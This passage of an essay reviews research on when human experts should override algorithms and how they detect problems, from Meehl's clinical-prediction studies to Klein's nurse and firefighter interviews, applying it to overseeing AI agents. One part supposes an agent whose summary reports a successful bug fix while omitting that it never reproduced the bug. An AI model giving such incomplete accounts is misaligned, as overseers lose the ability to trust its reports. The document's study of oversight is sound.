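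Meehl also proposed that clinicians record how confident they are, so that researchers could test whether their most confident overrides succeed. A clinician who is right in 40% of all overrides might be right in 80% of the few they feel surest about, and should then keep making those. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians, published between 1970 and 2011, and found only a small relationship between confidence and accuracy. Those studies looked at clinical judgments in general, so they don't quite answer Meehl's question about overriding a formula, but they do make it unwise to treat a feeling of certainty as if it were a decisive fact that the formula lacks.

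### Later reviews, and what they left out

The largest review, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and clearly less accurate in 8. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons. According to Recht, the statistical method did better in 52% of these, the two performed similarly in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

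The eight exceptions in the larger review do not seem to show where human judgment is strongest. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked for a pattern in an early version of the same data and found none. The exceptions did not cluster in one field or profession. Experience and years of training also made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formulas.

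Grove and Meehl report that clinicians in most of these studies had all the information the formula had and more, and that the formula never had more than the clinician. The common objection that the studies restrict clinicians to the information a formula can use is therefore mostly false. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for instance, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, plus further test results, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

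So extra information is not enough. The 2000 review found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. An interview probably gives a clinician many more reasons to think someone is an exception, but few as good as a broken leg.

The reviews provide much less evidence about rare, decisive facts. If such a fact turns up in one case in 100 and always reverses the formula's prediction, an overseer who overrides only in those cases will beat the formula by at most one percentage point. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy, so they would have recorded this result as a tie.

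Most of the studies also compared the clinician's prediction with the formula's in every case, so they did not measure how accurate the formula would be if clinicians occasionally overrode it. A clinician can be less accurate than a formula overall and still be right in the few cases where they know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out, such as a patient's broken leg.

Grove and Meehl also excluded studies in which each side had information that the other lacked, because the results would be hard to interpret. But a nurse using hospital software is usually in this position, and the software may have processed thousands of records the nurse has never seen. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict, too, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. That was fair for their purpose, but an overseer's job is to choose when to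 step in.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) suggests that doctors and diagnostic rules differ largely because they use different thresholds of evidence for calling a patient ill, so a cautious doctor can score lower on accuracy and still make sensible decisions.

One early study suggests that people are better at supplying facts than at combining them. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and many were clinicians' impressionistic judgments. Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients imply that the scale was correct about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later attributed the advantage of formulas largely to their consistency and their use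 of weak cues.

### Recht's reading of the dispute

Recht, a computer scientist, accepts the evidence and argues that the formulas win almost by definition. Meehl's contest has a small set of possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and a score averaged over many cases. Recht calls this a rigged game and gives a short derivation to show why.

Begin by sorting people into groups with identical data. Anyone who predicts from those data alone has to make the same prediction for everyone in a group. If 70 of 100 patients with the same record stay well, the most accurate policy is to predict "well" for all of them and be right 70 times. More generally, let q be the share of a group that has the outcome, p the prediction for that group, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the scores the prediction earns when the outcome does and does not occur. The group's average score is

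q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on q and the scoring rule. If the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, the best forecast is q itself, here 70%. A formula that estimates q by counting past cases will be hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of metric determines which procedure is best.

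The derivation also shows that an overseer can beat the formula by using a private fact to treat people with identical records differently. Suppose the nurse knows that 5 of the 100 patients have just lost their only carer, and all 5 will end up back in hospital. By changing the prediction for those 5, the nurse gets 75 right instead of 70. If the formula already had the right value of q, the nurse could not have made this gain by thinking harder about the record the patients share.

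Real formulas often have the wrong value. Recht points out that populations change faster than people update the rules, and that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. If an overseer knows that the hospital now admits much sicker patients than it did when the formula's makers collected their data, that fact is relevant to every case.

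Recht also objects to judging decisions only by their average results, because doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and because the person affected cares more about their own outcome than about the average. The objection about missing benefits is a good one, and it applies to the nurse who wants to spare a widower a week alone. The patient's concern for their own outcome is a less convincing reason to override a forecast, because neither the clinician nor the patient knows in advance whether this particular hunch is right. A patient who cares only about their own recovery still has good reason to ask how often the clinician's hunches have been right before.

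### How to test whether an expert adds information

Meehl's actuary needs a record of past overrides, which many organisations don't have. Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a test that needs only the expert's predictions, the system's inputs and the true outcomes. It checks whether the expert can distinguish between cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart.

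In the simplest case, two patients have identical chest X-rays, but only one has a collapsed lung. An algorithm that uses only the X-ray must give the same answer for both. If a doctor can pick out the patient with the collapsed lung more often than chance over many such pairs, the doctor must know something that the X-ray does not show.

Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so the researchers use a looser standard. They first choose a class of algorithms to compare with the expert, such as every model a hospital could realistically use. They then divide the cases into groups within which none of those algorithms predicts the outcome to any useful degree. Formally, a group S is "α-indistinguishable" if, for every algorithm f in the class,

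|covariance of f's prediction and the true outcome, within S| ≤ α

where α is a small number. The algorithms may know a lot about the group as a whole, for example that 70% of its members are ill, but they can't say which members.

The researchers next calculate the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes inside each group. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the share of cases in which the expert says "ill" and the patient is ill, minus the share expected if the expert were guessing. If the covariance is clearly above zero, the expert is adding information. Within each group, the researchers then fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion. Where the expert adds nothing, the formula gives that opinion no weight. They prove that, compared with any algorithm in the class, this lowers the average squared error in a group by at least four times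 the squared covariance, less an allowance of 2α.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms detected atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, about equally well. But in a group of 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, every algorithm marked every patient positive, while the radiologists could partly distinguish patients with the condition from those without it.

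The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had atelectasis and 42 did not. From this one can work out what would have happened if each radiologist had overridden the algorithms at every disagreement:

| | Patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Patients wrongly cleared (of 106) | Right answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
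| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists had real information about which patients had atelectasis (a collapsed lung). The first, for example, cleared 43% of the patients without it and only 16% of those with it. Yet overriding the algorithms based on that information would have produced one more right answer for each of two radiologists and nine fewer for the third. If missing a collapsed lung is even slightly worse than a false alarm, overriding would have been a mistake for all three.

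The paper reports that radiologists outperformed every algorithm in this group, which is true on its chosen measure, a correlation that gives no credit for giving every patient the same answer. A radiologist's reading is more useful for adjusting a probability. The chance of atelectasis for a patient in this group is 72% before the first radiologist's reading. It rises to 79% if the radiologist sees the condition and falls to 49% if the radiologist does not. That fall might justify another scan, but it is much weaker evidence than a broken leg.

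These radiologists also had no private information in the strict sense, since they saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did. They must have seen something in it that the eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might learn to see it too. Alur and colleagues think the results understate what doctors could add if they also examined the patient. That is plausible, but the case of Sarbin's counsellors is a reason not to assume it. The answers treated as correct were the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, this may have made the three being tested look more accurate than they were.

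A second experiment comes closer to a case where people have private information. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. But among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, people's guesses still correlated with the results. They could see the whole photograph, so they may have used details that the 33 features left out.

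Passing the test therefore shows that an expert has information that a particular class of algorithms lacks. The test assumes that the cases keep coming from the same population and that the prediction does not affect the outcome. The second assumption holds for diagnosing a collapsed lung, because the lung is in the same state whatever the doctor says. It fails for a discharge decision, because keeping the man in hospital changes what happens to him.

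### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

An overseer with private information can still use it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. One fault the paper studies is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A nurse would make this mistake by counting good blood results and the software's recommendation as separate reasons to discharge a patient, when the software had relied on those same results.

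Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a different fault, which they call naïve advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and they use much the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and is exactly right about everything in its data. A manager reads the same data less well and would forecast 80 for each. The manager has no private information about the first product, but knows that a customer has just ordered 60 extra units of the second, and so forecasts 140 for that one. If the manager gives the two forecasts equal weight, the results look like this:

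| | Algorithm | Manager | Average of the two | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private information | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Extra order of 60 units | 100 | 140 | 120 | 160 |

The manager moves too far from the algorithm's forecast on the first product and stays too close to it on the second. No fixed weight on that forecast gets both products right. Trusting the algorithm completely gives the right answer for the first product but misses the second by 60, while ignoring it misses both by 20. The manager should start from the algorithm's forecast and add only the effect of the private fact, which gives 100 and 160.

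Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this pattern in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling such people either to trust the algorithm more or to trust it less would therefore fix one mistake and make the other worse.

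In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their facts the algorithm lacked. A third experiment tried to get people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only when they had such private information. This reduced error by 34%. Forecasting product demand in an online study is very different from making decisions in a hospital ward, but the remedy is easy to apply and does not depend on the overseer being more skilled than the system.

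Another approach is to ask the expert a different question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that only they have. The paper proves that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. The manager's forecast of 140 combines a useful fact, the extra order, with a poor reading of the shared data, while the answer "add 60" leaves out that poor reading.

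*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimate how precise their own information is and less because they underrate the AI. Overseers may make the same mistake. The best policy in the study lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and passes the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction.

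Automating the cases where the system is confident would go wrong in a broken-leg case. Without information about the leg, the sociologist's equation would stay at 90% and nobody would ask the family doctor. An organisation that uses this policy still needs a way for people to report facts that the system lacks.

Overseers also need to know whether the system lacks their fact, which is becoming harder to tell. In the 1950s a formula used a few numbers, and anyone could see what it left out. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, including material that once only a person could read. If a chaplain has mentioned the wife's death in the notes, the discharge software may already have allowed for it. A nurse who knows only that the software "uses the patient record" can't be sure without looking for the death in the notes or asking what the software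 assumed about the man's care at home.

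## How experts notice that something is wrong

Overseers often sense that an output is wrong before they can name a fact the system lacks. Klein and other researchers in naturalistic decision-making have interviewed firefighters, nurses and naval officers about how such suspicions arise.

### The recognition-primed decision model

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. The commanders had an average of 23 years of firefighting experience. Each described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it on a timeline, looking for decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. They found 156 in 32 incidents.

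Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, recalls that his research team expected fire commanders under pressure to compare perhaps two options. The commanders insisted that they hardly ever compared options. At 127 of the 156 decision points, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. They compared options at only 18, eight of them during a week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was far outside the local crews' experience. At the other 11, they had to invent a course of action. Most decisions took less than a minute. The counts depend partly on what the researchers counted as a decision, because commanders often saw no alternative until an interviewer suggested one that a novice might try.

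The team used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model. According to Klein, a person who recognises a type of situation knows which goals are sensible, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond. They choose the usual response and, if a mistake would have serious consequences, imagine carrying it out first. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or consider another. In one incident, a naval officer considered firing chaff to distract incoming missiles. The officer imagined doing so, realised that the chaff might send a missile towards the flagship their own ship was protecting, and dropped the idea.

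People also notice that they have misread a situation when events don't match their expectations. One officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at the back, where the fire seemed to be centered. The water had less effect than it should have. The officer backed off, tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

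The officer put the decision down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the mismatch was the cue, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together and here they did not. The officer could not say what was wrong, but the crew lost very little by leaving the house and could have died if they had stayed, so even a slight suspicion would have justified the order.

Another commander believed that the crew's water was reaching the heart of a fire and waited for the white smoke that would confirm it. When none appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was. An expectation this specific is easy to check, unlike a general sense that things are going well. But such mismatches account for only three of the study's 156 decision points, so the study provides far more evidence about how experts act on a familiar pattern than about how they detect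 a false one.

### Two nurses and one infant

In *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues define problem detection as the process by which people first become concerned that events may be going wrong in a way that could require action. They distinguish this from working out what the problem is, which the officer in the burning house did only when the floor fell in.

They drew on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with nurses, weather forecasters, naval officers, fireground commanders and others. They also interviewed five wildland firefighters about retreating to safety and three surgeons about difficult gallbladder operations.

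The leading theory at the time came from a 1986 paper by Cowan, a management researcher. It held that small gaps between what is happening and what a person wants to happen build up until they pass a threshold. The person then notices them and decides whether they amount to a problem. Cowan had not derived the theory from records of real cases, and Klein and colleagues found that it did not fit their own cases.

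Their main example comes from a neonatal intensive care unit, where an experienced nurse was supervising a new nurse near the end of her training. Walking past an incubator, the experienced nurse noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature. The baby's heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. When asked, the trainee said the baby seemed sleepy.

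The trainee had seen the baby's temperature fall over four readings, thought the baby was getting cold, and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her supervisor, an experienced nurse, took the readings as a sign of illness and fetched a doctor, who immediately started antibiotics and ordered tests. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

Klein and colleagues argue that the experienced nurse was suspicious from the first glance, and found most of the warning signs because she then went looking for them. This is their reply to a possible defence of the threshold theory, that she had simply collected more signs. The trainee already knew about the temperature and the sleepiness, and could probably have seen the difference in skin colour if someone had pointed it out, but she didn't know what early sepsis looks like well enough to connect these observations.

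The threshold theory also does not easily explain why the nurses differed. Both wanted a warm, healthy baby, so the gap between the baby's actual condition and the desired one was the same for both. Klein and colleagues argue that people detect problems by comparing what they see with what they expect, and the two nurses had different expectations. Expectations even determine what counts as a cue. The trainee treated each temperature reading as a separate fact to respond to, while the experienced nurse treated the downward trend as the cue.

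Klein and colleagues say that none of the cases they studied fit the threshold theory. But they mostly chose incidents with subtle signs, because those are the hardest to explain, so we can't tell from their review how often people notice trouble in the way Cowan described. They accept that discrepancies sometimes accumulate, and that some problems are obvious to anyone. In one naval exercise, a crew expecting about 40 attacking aircraft mistook a group of six for the first wave. Then more than 30 appeared from another direction, which made it obvious that the six had been a decoy.

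The case of the two nurses appears in a 1993 article by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, based on interviews with about 20 experienced neonatal nurses. These nurses could sometimes tell that a very small baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. When researchers asked how, the nurses credited experience or intuition. The researchers then asked what they had seen at each point in particular cases, and compiled a list of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature.

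Klein reports that the head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach the cues to the nurses, including those who had supplied them. An overseer who can say only that an output "looks wrong" may therefore have good reasons that careful questioning would bring out. Other people can then check those reasons, and a designer may be able to build some of them into the system.

Medical guidance also allows for impressions that staff can't break down into separate signs. NICE's *Risk factors and clinical indicators* (2021), guidance for England's health service, lists a baby who "appears ill to a healthcare professional" among the possible signs of late-onset infection. It also lists a parent's concern about a change in the baby's behaviour.

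### How a frame selects the data

Klein and colleagues explain the nurses' disagreement with their data/frame model. A frame is a story or other pattern, such as "this baby is cold", that a person uses to make sense of a situation. It is the part of the person's world model that they are applying to the case. A few observations suggest a frame, and the person then uses it to decide what else to look for and which observations matter. Under the trainee's frame, the obvious next step was to check the incubator, while under her supervisor's it was to look for further signs of infection, such as a heel that would not stop bleeding.

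When something does not fit, a person can keep the frame by explaining the anomaly away, begin to question the frame, or replace it with another. In this model, detecting a problem means starting to question the frame. Klein and colleagues add that in subtle cases, noticing the cue and changing the frame may be a single act. The experienced nurse did not see mottled skin and then work out what it might mean, since seeing it as abnormal already meant suspecting illness. (The plausibility transition model, a later theory from the same tradition, follows how people move from one such story to the next.)

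Klein and colleagues use the model to predict the opposite of what Cowan does. They expect someone who has explained away several small anomalies to become more attached to their frame, until it suddenly collapses. They had not tested this, but it fits studies of real and simulated emergencies in nuclear plants and steel mills. Operators tended to hold on to an explanation that had been reasonable at first, and people who arrived later often found the real fault. An overseer who has spent hours excusing an AI agent's odd results may likewise judge the next one less well than a colleague who has just started.

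Explaining away evidence is sometimes right, though. Another neonatal nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. A quick strip test read between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. The nurse repeated the test several times and still did not believe it. She thought the strips might be faulty, or that she might have washed the blood off with water at the wrong temperature. Eventually she asked a laboratory worker who was on the unit to run a proper test, which read 25.

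This nurse was in effect overriding an instrument because its output was implausible. Like the operators in the steel mills, she was also finding reasons to doubt the readings that contradicted her. A person doing this can't easily tell whether they are being perceptive or stubborn. The independent test settled the question, and it would have been equally useful if she had been wrong.

Expectations also let people notice when something is missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared to defend the ship, but noticed that no other ship in the area was reporting a missile. Any ship nearby should have detected it and warned the others. He correctly concluded that the report was probably false and turned most of his attention to other matters, while keeping the ship's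 defences ready.

Silence is strong evidence of a false alarm only when a real problem would almost certainly have prompted reports. Suppose other ships would report a real missile 95% of the time and would never report one that did not exist. Silence is then 20 times as likely if the first report is false as if it is true. If the other ships' radios were down, their silence would not be evidence either way. Someone who did not know what those ships normally report could not have made the inference, because the commander's screens would not have shown that any messages were missing.

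### The missing false-alarm rate

In almost all of these stories, the expert was right. Researchers collected them from people who already knew the outcome, and false alarms are rarely memorable. The nurse with the blood-sugar strips would probably have forgotten the episode if the laboratory test had come back normal. Such interviews therefore cannot provide a false-alarm rate, and without one we cannot calculate how much weight an expert's suspicion deserves.

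Militello (1995) partly corrected this in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*. Interviewers asked 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies. Each nurse first described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected it and one in which the nurse had missed it. Because they asked for one case of each kind, the study does not show how common each kind is.

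That matters a great deal with this disease because its early signs, such as a swelling belly, are likely to appear in any baby at some point in intensive care, but only about 1% to 8% of the babies admitted develop it. Suppose that 50 babies in 1,000 develop the disease and that two nurses each suspect it in 40 of them. The first nurse also suspects it in 190 of the 950 other babies, and the second in only 10. The first nurse's suspicions are therefore right 17% of the time and the second's 80%, but either nurse could give an interviewer 40 true stories of catching the disease early.

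The nurses in the study allowed for this uncertainty. When they saw one or two early bowel signs, they watched more closely. If signs of infection appeared as well, they usually told a doctor or senior nurse. They treated any late sign, such as a hard belly, as an emergency. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones. This may be because even the less experienced nurses had at least two years in nursing. Five people are also too few to show whether experience made a difference.

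The firefighter study has a similar gap, because Klein and colleagues examined how commanders made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. Hindsight may also have changed the accounts. When the officer described the strange quiet in the burning house, he already knew there had been a fire beneath the floor, and that may have affected which details he remembered.

Judging an aircraft's intentions looks much safer than it is when people hear only about the cases that ended well. Two events in the Persian Gulf in 1988 illustrate this. In one, Iranian fighter jets circled closer and closer to an American cruiser and the flagship it was escorting, and locked a targeting radar onto one of the ships. The cruiser's commander would have been entitled to fire, but he could not imagine pilots on a real attack making themselves so conspicuous, and judged that they were only harassing him.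 He held fire and decided how close he would let them come, and the jets eventually left. Klein does not claim that holding fire was clearly the right decision. In the other event, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down a commercial airliner by mistake.

A similar problem affects the finding that neonatal nurses were vigilant in half of the incidents where they detected a problem. Klein and colleagues suggest that vigilance helped the nurses see early signs. It may well have, but nobody recorded how often the same nurses were vigilant when nothing was wrong, or how many healthy babies they worried about while vigilant.

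Researchers in this field know that interviews have limits. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. They also point out that laboratory experiments usually give people a problem to solve, which leaves out the step of noticing the problem. In the firefighter study, the interviewers tried to guard against their own bias by first pressing commanders for signs that they had compared options. Klein's group has also tested parts of the recognition-primed model and found, for example, that the first move a skilled chess player thinks of is usually reasonable.

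These are good reasons to take the interviews seriously as an account of how experts think. The chess result supports the claim that experience brings good options to mind, but it does not show that an expert's sense of unease is reliable. To test that, researchers need to give people some cases where something is wrong and some where nothing is, and count both misses and false alarms.

*Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis in preterm infants* describes an experiment of this kind. Clinicians looked at recordings of premature babies' vital signs and judged whether each baby had developed sepsis. They recognised 53% of the recordings from babies with sepsis and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. Their alarms therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, far below the ratio of about 25 in the small study of doctors' gut feelings about sick children.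 If one baby in ten has sepsis, an alarm raises the chance to 23%. That may be enough to justify a blood test, but the baby is still more likely to be well than ill.

The clinicians typically judged 67% of the recordings correctly, and 82% when they felt very confident. This gives some support to Meehl's suggestion that people record how sure they are. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did better than the other groups. But all of the clinicians saw only graphs, not the mottled skin or bleeding heel that alerted the nurse in the interview study, so the results may underestimate how well they could do at the bedside.

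Gregg (2015), in *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, gave nurses case studies with and without signs of a hospital-acquired infection. Time pressure seemed to make them worse at detecting a problem. Without time pressure, a single risk factor, such as a catheter left in place for a long time, was enough to put them on alert. Experienced nurses were more likely than novices to identify the infection correctly once they had seen all the information. This supports the idea that experts connect cues better, though the finding is more about identifying a problem than noticing one.

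*Nurses' critical event risk assessments* found no sign that nurses used special knowledge that made their risk judgments more accurate. Thompson and Yang complain in *Nurses' Decisions, Irreducible Uncertainty and Maximizing Nurses' Contribution to Patient Safety* that the profession regards intuition as the mark of an expert but rarely examines intuitive judgments. The accuracy of expert intuition probably depends largely on the setting, since experience teaches people accurate expectations only where cues are reliable and feedback is good.

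### When the overseer sees only a summary

Most of the experts in these stories were on the scene, whereas the overseer of an AI agent may see only the agent's own report. Suppose the experienced nurse had been at a desk, reading the trainee's notes: "Temperature low, incubator heat raised, baby sleepy." The notes would have been accurate and looked fine, but they would have left out the mottled skin and the bleeding heel, because the trainee had not seen either as important.

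A summary is shaped by its writer's frame, or by whatever serves as one in an AI system. Reading it is a good way to check whether the story makes sense, but a story based on a wrong frame can still make sense, because the facts that would contradict it are the ones most likely to be missing. None of these interview studies involved modern AI agents, so applying them here is an inference. However, Klein and colleagues predicted that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation would notice early signs of trouble more slowly than people who have to build their own picture.

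They did not test this prediction, but they cite two related findings. In a 1994 study by Layton and colleagues, people who reviewed a machine's proposed solutions missed flaws in them. In a 2001 study by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots in simulated flights had to accept or reject an automated system's recommendations. The pilots often missed recommendations that conflicted with safe flying because they could not foresee how the changes would affect the aircraft later.

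Information can also be missing because nobody had it when they made the plan. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, describe an army helicopter commander who was flying soldiers to a house to capture someone. Three minutes from the house, the commander saw a wall around it that had not been in the images available before the flight, and the soldiers had no ladders. A reviewer checking the plan against those images would have found nothing wrong.

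Seeing only a summary makes an overseer's approvals weaker evidence, as well as their objections. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and an overseer flags 60% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. When this overseer feels no alarm, the chance of an error falls to about 0.4%. If a summary hides most of the cues, so that the overseer flags only 10% of wrong outputs and still 5% of right ones, the absence of alarm lowers the chance of an error only from 1% to about 0.95%, and an alarm raises it only to 2%. The overseer then adds very little, even if they read every summary carefully and feel comfortable with nearly all of them.

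Overseers can recover some of what they lose by deciding what they expect before they read the summary. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug might expect it to reproduce the bug, change a few lines, and rerun the tests that had failed. If the agent reports a successful fix but doesn't mention reproducing the bug, the overseer can notice the omission, much as the naval commander noticed that no other ship had reported a missile. An overseer who starts with the summary is more likely to accept its framing and consider only what it includes.

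Overseers can also ask to see the underlying record, including the order and timing of events. The falling temperature was most informative as a series of four readings, and a summary that gave only the latest one would have hidden the trend. Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small cuts, using a camera, told Klein and colleagues that they miss the feel of the tissue. If they can't identify the anatomy on the screen, they can switch to open surgery. One surgeon described allowing five more minutes to find the right duct before switching. An overseer could set a similar limit on how long to puzzle over an agent's summary before opening the logs.

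## When an implausible output is right and a plausible one is wrong

Whether an output seems plausible to an overseer depends partly on what the overseer can imagine, so a true output can seem absurd and a false one natural. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (2023), try to explain how people make these judgments.

### How people decide that a story makes sense

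In the plausibility transition model, people start looking for an explanation when something surprises them or they realise they don't understand it. They build a causal story, which is a chain of states leading from some starting point to the thing they want to explain, and try to imagine each state turning into the next. It is easy to imagine a bottle rolling off a shelf and smashing. If the bottle melts instead, the story has a gap, because nothing most people know about falling bottles would make one melt.

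When a story has a gap, the person can look for more information, look for a fault in the awkward data, make an assumption, or add detail. For example, someone could save the story of the melting bottle by assuming that the floor was as hot as an oven. These repairs take mental effort, which Klein and colleagues call cognitive strain. If the strain becomes too great, the person loses confidence in the story and looks for another, or takes a previously dismissed one more seriously. If the links are easy to make, the person is satisfied and stops looking.

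The model extends the older data/frame model, in which people fit what they see to a frame, by describing how they test each link. It implies that plausibility depends on which causes a person knows, so someone who has never heard of an event's true cause will find the true story hard to imagine. It also implies that people stop looking when a story feels complete, even if they have not checked it.

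The evidence for the model is thin. Klein and colleagues had collected a convenience sample of 73 cases, with no selection criteria, for an earlier project on explanation. They kept 23 that had more detail and came from more reliable sources. The cases were written accounts from books, magazines, newspapers and social media. Klein alone read them, imagined himself as the protagonist, and worked out the model from what he found.

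Another reader might have found different steps in the same cases. People who write to explain an event also tend to arrange it as a story, which could make story-building look more universal than it is. A convenience sample cannot show how often people reason this way, or how often they are right when they do. Klein and colleagues call the work exploratory and suggest ways to test it, such as checking their prediction that efforts to close a gap will end abruptly, when the pieces fit together, rather than gradually.

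The accidents involving Air France flight 447, the *Royal Majesty* and the USS *Vincennes* were all among the 23 cases, so they cannot independently confirm the model. We can still use them to examine whether plausibility led the people involved to the truth, but like the experts' stories in the interview studies, they cannot show how often it does. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) also warn in *Behind Human Error* that knowing an outcome biases judgments about the process that led to it.

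### An implausible alarm that was false

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is the best-known success of a plausibility check. The Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov expected a real attack to be larger because, according to Russia Matters, he had heard in many briefings that an American nuclear strike would be massive. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite technology. He reported a false alarm, and investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

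If Petrov's briefings were accurate, his reasoning was sound, because a real attack would almost never consist of five missiles, whereas a faulty detector could report almost any number. But if American planners had decided to open with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

Ground-based radar could settle whether missiles had been launched, and it showed none. However, it could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, some minutes after the satellites reported a launch. The absence of missiles on radar was therefore weak evidence against a launch at first and became strong evidence only as those minutes passed.

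Even with these reasons, Petrov was far from sure. In an interview with *TIME*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he recalled putting the chance that the warnings were real at 50-50, and not wanting to be responsible for starting a third world war. If that is accurate, the alarm's implausibility only brought him to even odds, and he decided by weighing the consequences of each possible mistake. Reporting a false attack could have started a nuclear war, while dismissing a real one would have left his commanders less time to respond, though radar would soon have revealed the mistake. His recollections date from long afterwards and emphasise different reasons, so it is unclear how much each reason mattered on the night.

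### True outputs that made no sense

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched off the protections that normally prevent a stall. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls raised it. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), a stall warning sounded briefly, then continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. All 228 people on board died.

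The stall warning was correct each time it sounded, because the angle of the wings to the air was above the threshold. The pilot left no explanation of his thinking, but BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the protections were working. He may also have thought the plane was going too fast. The airflow was noisy and the aircraft was shaking, which some training material wrongly described as a sign of excessive speed as well as of a stall. He said he had "the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the brakes on the wings.

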